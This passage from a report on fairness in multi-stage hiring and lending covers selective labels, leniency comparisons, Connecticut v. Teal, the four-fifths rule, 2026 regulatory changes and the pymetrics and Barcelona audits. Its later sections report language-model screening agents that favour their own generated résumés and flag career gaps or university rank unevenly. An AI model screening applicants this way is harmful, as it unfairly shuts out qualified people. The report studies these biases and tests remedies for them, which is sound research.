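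In the first plan above, 42 people who would otherwise have been refused get a loan they can repay and a better credit record. The other 58 face debt collection and a record that may shut them out of later credit. The lender's loss of 74 includes none of these effects. What the lender learns helps later applicants like the 42, but not the people who default. Lending small amounts or writing off the debts of people in the test would shift the cost to the lender, but people may repay a small or forgivable loan differently from an ordinary one. The case for random lending is therefore strongest near the cut-off and after cheap checks, and weak for applicants whose files already show that they are likely to default.

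### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Organisations' records often contain some accidental exploration because their decision-makers disagree. If a company assigns applications to recruiters at random, each recruiter sees the same mix of people. A lenient recruiter accepts some applicants whom a strict one would have rejected, so the company can observe their outcomes.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces a test called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two recruiters each get 1,000 randomly assigned applications. The lenient one interviews 400 people, of whom 200 do well. The strict one interviews 200, of whom 120 (60%) do well. To test a screening algorithm, the analyst has it rank the lenient recruiter's 400 interviewees and drops the bottom 200. If 140 of the remaining 200 did well, the algorithm's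 success rate is 70%, compared with the strict recruiter's 60% for the same number of interviews. The analyst doesn't have to guess any outcomes, and the test allows for recruiters having had unrecorded reasons for their choices.

The analyst can test the algorithm only at interview rates up to the lenient recruiter's 40%, and the algorithm chooses only among people that recruiter let through. If the recruiter rejected many applicants whom the algorithm would have picked, the 70% reflects both the recruiter's and the algorithm's choices, and the algorithm alone might do worse. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the approach on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

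The company Li and colleagues studied assigned applicants to résumé screeners at random. A screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The applicants whom strict screeners sent to interview were no more likely to be hired than those sent by lenient screeners. If screeners were good at spotting talent, strict screeners should have passed better candidates on average, because they kept only their favourites. The lack of a difference suggests that screeners were not picking out strong applicants for reasons missing from the file, which supports the assumption behind the weighted estimates.

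They also used differences in screeners' leniency to study borderline applicants, whom a lenient screener would interview and a strict one would not. The company hired 8.5% of the borderline applicants the exploring algorithm scored highly and 6.3% of those it scored low. For the ordinary algorithm, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. These comparisons need fewer assumptions than the weighted estimates and agree with them in direction, but the reported standard errors imply that neither gap is distinguishable from zero. The clearest result is that, among borderline applicants, 4.5% of those the ordinary algorithm scored highly were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of those it scored low.

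Leniency comparisons are misleading if decision-makers differ in skill as well as in strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, published in January 2026, gives an example with three judges who each hear 600 cases of negligent people and 400 of diligent ones. The first judge finds 590 people liable, 570 of them correctly. The third finds 510 liable, but only 330 correctly. The first judge counts as harsher by the usual measure because he or she finds more people liable, but wrongly holds only 20 diligent people liable, compared with 180 for the third.

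Now suppose a finding of liability has no effect on negligent people but raises a diligent person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%. Of the diligent people, 42 become negligent after the first judge's decisions and 58 after the third's. A researcher would see that the first judge had 80 more findings of liability and 16 fewer people who were later negligent, and would conclude that liability deters negligence, even though its only effect was to make some diligent people negligent.

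Recruiters could mislead an analyst in the same way. A recruiter who interviews more people may be better at recognizing good applicants, in which case the extra interviewees are not the borderline cases that the analysis assumes. Li and colleagues found that strict and lenient screeners seemed to rank applicants in a similar order, but they could check this only for characteristics on file.

### Randomizing the advice

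An organisation can also leave every decision to its staff and randomize what they see. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for judging AI systems under selective labels and applied in criminal justice. Their design randomizes whether the decision-maker receives an AI recommendation in each case.

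This allows one useful comparison without the missing outcomes. Suppose recruiters handle 1,000 random applications with recommendations and 1,000 without. Both sets contain about the same unknown number of able people, N. If the recruiters make 60 successful hires with the recommendations and 50 without, they miss N − 60 able people in the first set and N − 50 in the second. The recommendations therefore helped them find 10 more, whatever N is. The number of unsuccessful hires in each set is also on record.

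Aka and colleagues' hiring experiment has the same structure, since it randomized whether a recruiter saw the AI interview report. Nobody has to select an applicant at random, so the design avoids most of the costs of random lending. But it tests the recommendations only as recruiters use them. If recruiters ignore advice to interview people with weak résumés, the experiment will not show how those people would have done.

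## What the law and audits compare at each stage

An employer whose final choices look balanced can still break US law at an earlier stage. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut welfare agency had provisionally promoted four Black employees to supervisor, and they had done the job for almost two years. To keep the job, they had to pass a selection process that began with a written test. All four failed the test, and the agency stopped considering them.

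| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted after passing | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, out of all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The state made these promotions more than a year after the four employees sued and about a month before the trial. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. According to the appeals court, it then applied an affirmative-action programme. The state argued that Black candidates had come out ahead at the "bottom line" and that this was a complete defence.

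Five of the nine justices disagreed. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to classify applicants in a way that deprives "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, read this as protecting each candidate's chance to compete on job-related criteria. Promoting 11 Black candidates did not help the 22 who had failed the test. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 would have advanced to the next step instead of 26.

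Under *Teal*, the state could still defend the test, despite its unequal pass rates, by showing that it measured skills a supervisor needs. The ruling therefore requires less than local fairness, which is met only when pass rates are equal at every stage, however good the test is.

Justice Powell's dissent argued that the state should be allowed to defend itself with group figures because the four employees had built their case on them. He also expected employers to respond by dropping tests, paying for expensive studies to defend them, or hiring by quota. An employer could also avoid the ruling by merging the test into a single overall decision. Only the final promotion rates would then count, and the employer could promote fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had.

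Powell was right that a lot depends on where an employer divides one stage from the next. Congress dealt with part of this problem in a 1991 law. Under that law, someone who challenges a selection process must normally show which practice caused the gap, but may treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated.

### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. As a rule of thumb, the agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, which means an impact ratio below 0.8. The test in *Teal* had a ratio of 0.68.

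The Guidelines begin with the whole process. If it has an adverse impact, the employer should check each component and validate those responsible by showing they are related to the job. If the whole process has no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually act against a single component. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Teal* that this policy only describes how the agencies use their discretion, and a rejected applicant can still sue over one stage.

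In the invented pool, the impact ratio for group B is 0.71 at the résumé stage, 0.94 at the hiring stage and 0.66 over the whole process. Because the whole process fails, the employer has to look at its components, and only the résumé screen fails.

The employer has a reasonable defence, because 68% of applicants with strong résumés would succeed, compared with 42% of those with weak ones. But since 1991 the law has also let challengers win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that serves the employer's needs and the employer refuses to adopt it. If the employer chose 8,000 interviewees by lottery, then hired the 4,000 who ranked highest on résumé and interview together, about 69% of its hires would succeed, slightly more than under its present process, and it would interview both groups at the same rate.

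The hiring stage, which had passed before, would then fail the audit. The employer would hire 57% of A's interviewees and 43% of B's, a ratio of 0.76, because more of B's interviewees would have weak résumés. The overall ratio would still rise from 0.66 to 0.76.

The rule has other quirks:

- Two stages with ratios of 0.85 both pass, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.72 and fails. A challenger might then struggle to name one practice that caused the gap.
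- A lenient stage can pass while rejecting one group far more often. If 96% of one group and 80% of another get through, the ratio is 0.83, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.
- Small numbers can hide a gap. With only 100 applicants from each group, the invented employer would interview 48 from A and 34 from B, which is just statistically significant. It would hire about 25 and 16, which is not, even though the ratio is lower.

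Calculating an impact ratio requires only counts of how many people in each group entered a stage and how many passed it. Validating a stage is harder because it often involves comparing scores with job performance. The distortions that make admissions tests look weak among admitted students also affect this comparison.

### The rules in December 2026

The table lists the main rules that bear on selection in stages.

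| Rule | Stages it reaches | Records it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines | Any stage of hiring or promotion | Applicants and selections for each job by race and sex, and the same for each component if the whole process has an adverse impact |
| US credit rules (Regulation B) | From before the application to the end of the loan | Applications and decisions, generally for 25 months in consumer lending |
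| Age discrimination law, as applied in *Mobley v. Workday* | Automated screening | The vendor's recommendations at many employers, and applicants' ages |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Any stage that relies on a covered automated tool | The tool's selection or scoring rates by sex and race |
| EU AI Act | Any stage that uses AI, from targeted job adverts to the evaluation of candidates | System logs and monitoring data |

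Congress has not repealed Title VII's ban on disparate impact, but the federal government now opposes enforcing it. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them, including in the Uniform Guidelines. The office's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind the courts. According to Mondaq, the opinion would also presume that common selection procedures are lawful, so employers would no longer need the formal validation studies that the Guidelines require.

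The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and that federal agencies must still use job-related procedures. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

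Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported on 8 October that the EEOC had voted to drop its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories. Some employers do this screening on the application form, while others wait until they have chosen a finalist.

In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the workforce reports that employers file with it. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the requirement is 60 years old and covers tens of thousands of private employers. The reports count employees, who have already passed every stage, so they cannot show where applicants dropped out. But they do give the agency a regular view of the result of the whole process.

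Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, and *Teal* still binds the lower courts. But applicants usually see only their own rejection, not the employer's pass rates. With less federal enforcement, applicants and their lawyers have to do more of the work of obtaining those records. A separate EEOC rule requires private employers to keep application forms for one year, which may be too short to compare them with later job performance.

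*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether applicants can sue the company that supplies the screening software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2024 the court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to bring age discrimination claims together. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. A case like this could bring out screening records from many employers at once, a collection that no single employer has.

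US credit rules apply even before someone submits an application. Regulation B forbids lenders to discourage people, on a prohibited basis such as race, from applying for credit, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2024 that the underlying law protects prospective applicants. An audit of a lender's files cannot find people who never applied because the lender discouraged them. For most loans other than mortgages, Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking applicants about race. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed narrowing the definition of discouragement and removing disparate-impact liability from the regulation.

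New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not cover the rest of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, in which only about 20 of 391 covered employers (5%) had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8.

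That figure is weak evidence about the tools in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that employers have discretion over whether they count as covered. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it is not covered, so the published audits may well be skewed towards favourable results.

The EU AI Act classes AI used for recruitment and selection as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after a system goes into use. According to *Applied and Filtered*, an amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. Employers will have to keep a system's logs for at least six months, which is long enough to compare pass rates but often too short to learn how the people hired performed.

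### Pymetrics and the problem of pooling

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model turns an applicant's play into a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers count a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The records cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

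Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90. The study's main table gives 0.84, apparently because it averages the ratios for individual positions. Both ratios meet the four-fifths rule.

Pooling data from different jobs can hide large gaps between groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A model recommends 40 Black and 70 white applicants for the first job, and 70 Black and 40 white applicants for the second. The pooled rates are equal, but each job has an impact ratio of 0.57. The researchers point out that the US guidelines apply to each job separately, whereas New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to let a vendor merge data from different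 positions and employers.

When they tested each position separately, they counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance, so they used a correction that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
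|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data to test, not of all 1,746. The affected positions received a much larger share of applications, partly because a gap is easier to establish when more people apply. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have received a recommendation. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 6 points in the pooled figures.

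The tests compare each group with the group that had the highest rate for that position. When several rates are uncertain, the highest tends to be high partly by luck, so this comparison exaggerates some gaps, especially where few people applied. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this problem.

Race is missing for about 60% of applicants. Some employers did not allow pymetrics to ask, and some applicants may not have answered. The researchers expect their counts to be too low, because they could not test positions where few people reported their race. The number of affected positions probably is too low, but the percentage could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differed from those who did not.

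### Learning from current employees

Pymetrics trained each model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from a random selection of people in its database. Current employees have passed every earlier stage and have not since resigned or been dismissed. A model trained this way learns what distinguishes the people an employer already has, which may not be what makes someone good at the job.

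The invented pool shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model compares the employer's 4,090 hires with its 20,000 applicants.

| Résumé, interview | Share of applicants | Share of hires | Hires' share divided by applicants' | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, good | 18.0% | 59.4% | 3.30 | 80% |
| Strong, poor | 12.0% | 13.2% | 1.10 | 50% |
| Weak, good | 21.0% | 15.4% | 0.73 | 70% |
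| Weak, poor | 49.0% | 12.0% | 0.24 | 30% |

The model would repeat the employer's main mistake by ranking people with strong résumés and poor interviews above people with weak résumés and good interviews, although the second group is more likely to succeed.

An employer could reduce the problem by choosing only its best performers as examples, though the old process would still have selected all of them, and the model would have no examples of employees who did badly. Pymetrics also adjusted its models to avoid adverse impact before using them. But equal rates on one set of people do not guarantee equal rates among the applicants for a particular job, and the same limit applies to fairness checks on past hires.

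Bommasani and colleagues had no data on interviews, hires or job performance. They treated a missing recommendation as a rejection. This seems reasonable for positions that drew 2,404 applications on average, but employers used the scores in different ways. The researchers also could not determine whether the models rejected able people from one group more often than from another, or whether the affected employers broke the law.

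### When many employers share a first stage

An impact ratio compares groups at one stage of one process, so it does not show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. Among applicants who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% got no recommendation. If rejections had been independent, at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have got none. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with less than 0.1% under the same assumption.

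One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a person's weak results carried over from one employer to the next. Another is that employers shared 42 of the models. Bommasani and colleagues found no such pattern in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections by different companies overlapped about as often as chance would predict.

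The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models to see what would have happened if they had applied more widely. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But when the researchers restricted each applicant to positions connected to their real applications, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

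Some first-stage gaps are also between groups that the law does not protect. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to favour résumés they generated. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The equivalent impact ratio for the human-written résumés is 0.63 to 0.81. An audit by race and sex would detect this gap only if some groups used the favoured model more than others.

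### Seven stages in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* follows candidates further than the pymetrics study does. It covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs at Barcelona's public employment agency from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns an analyst, and the analyst chooses search terms and searches TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

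Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference is not statistically significant. The shortlisting results change when the audit separates the vacancies by type.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
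| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The salary results probably cover only some of the vacancies. Analysts shortlisted 11.9% of men overall but no more than 9.5% in any salary band, so many vacancies with higher shortlisting rates must have had no recorded salary. The audit also counts pairings rather than people. If the same candidates appear many times, its significance tests overstate how certain the gaps are.

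Differences between sectors were larger. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies an impact ratio of 0.46. In healthcare, analysts shortlisted a higher share of women than of men. The audit had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, so it could not show how much of any gap these explain.

Some of the results for smaller groups are unreliable. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, but the 3.5% represents only 10 of 285 pairings. The audit also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of non-EU candidates to employers, from a group of 242. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because even one person out of 242 would be 0.41%.

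The data include no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may not have registered, analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of when they do so or which candidates a search excluded. No one can therefore calculate an impact ratio for the search stage, even though this is where the software acts.

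That undermines the audit's claim that the system would have passed an audit of the kind New York City requires. The claim rests on the similar shares of women among registered and hired candidates, but Local Law 144 concerns the tool's own selections, and the records needed to check those did not exist.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which alone would have narrowed the gap in percentage points. But the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also improved, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87 if the numbers of men and women were about equal. An audit of the shortlisting stage would have found adverse impact in 2017 but not in 2022.

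### Committees of language models

Researchers can observe every stage if they build the process themselves. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring by committees of language-model agents. They started with real, anonymized CVs and changed one detail at a time, such as a name that implies gender, the rank of a university or a gap in employment. Three agents, in the roles of technical lead, peer developer and recruiter, screened each CV. If it passed, three more agents in executive roles made the final decision. The study used three commercial language models and produced 311,494 records of scores, arguments, requests for further investigation and votes.

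Final hiring rates differed little between versions of the same CV, but assessments at earlier steps differed more. With one of the language models, committee members flagged concerns related to career gaps in their private assessments of 94% of CVs with a gap and 32% of CVs without one. CVs from top-tier universities scored 0.14 to 0.32 points higher than those from the lowest tier, but hiring rates differed by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

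The small differences in hiring may reflect how lenient the committees were. In the part of the study that tested remedies, they hired 92.5% of candidates before any remedy. Suppose group B's scores are a fifth of a standard deviation lower than group A's. A committee that hires 92.5% of group A would hire 89% of group B, a ratio of 0.96. If it hires only 5% of group A, it would hire about 3.3% of group B, a ratio of 0.65. Real employers hire a small share of applicants, so the same scores could produce much larger relative gaps in their final decisions.

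Zhao and colleagues then gave the models specific instructions, such as to require job-related evidence before treating a career gap as a risk. The study's combined index of unfairness fell by 72%, while the hiring rate fell by only 1.9 percentage points. A general reminder to be fair raised the index slightly. The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers built the index. Unequal treatment based on details such as university rank was the hardest to remove.

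The researchers asked the models to write the "private assessments", so these may not show how the models reached their decisions. Nobody carried out the requested investigations. Mentioning a career gap may be fair if the committee then judges it sensibly. The study had no information on how any candidate would have performed, and its main results cover only two occupations.

### Discrimination after the callback

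Many field experiments on hiring discrimination stop at the first stage. Researchers send matched applications from invented people and count callbacks, meaning invitations to an interview. They cannot observe later stages because the applicants are not real and cannot attend interviews.

*Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination after the Callback* (Quillian, Lee and Oliver, 2020) combined 12 experiments that continued to the job offer, with more than 13,000 applications. Applicants from the racial or ethnic majority received 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than comparable minority applicants.

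The minority applicants' callback rate was 1/1.53, or 0.65 times the majority's, and their overall rate of job offers was 1/2.45, or 0.41 times the majority's. By the product rule, minority applicants who got a callback were about 0.62 times as likely to receive an offer as majority applicants who got one. The later stage therefore added roughly as much disparity as the first. Weaker résumés explain the later gap in the invented pool, but they cannot explain it here because these experiments matched the applicants' qualifications.

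Experiments that continue to a job offer usually need people to play the applicants in person. These testers know what the study is about, and two people are harder to match than two résumés, so differences in the testers' behavior could account for some of the gap. Quillian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.21) between discrimination at the callback and the additional discrimination after it. An employer or auditor therefore cannot assume that a fair shortlist will lead to fair offers, or use the gap in callbacks to estimate the gap that arises later.
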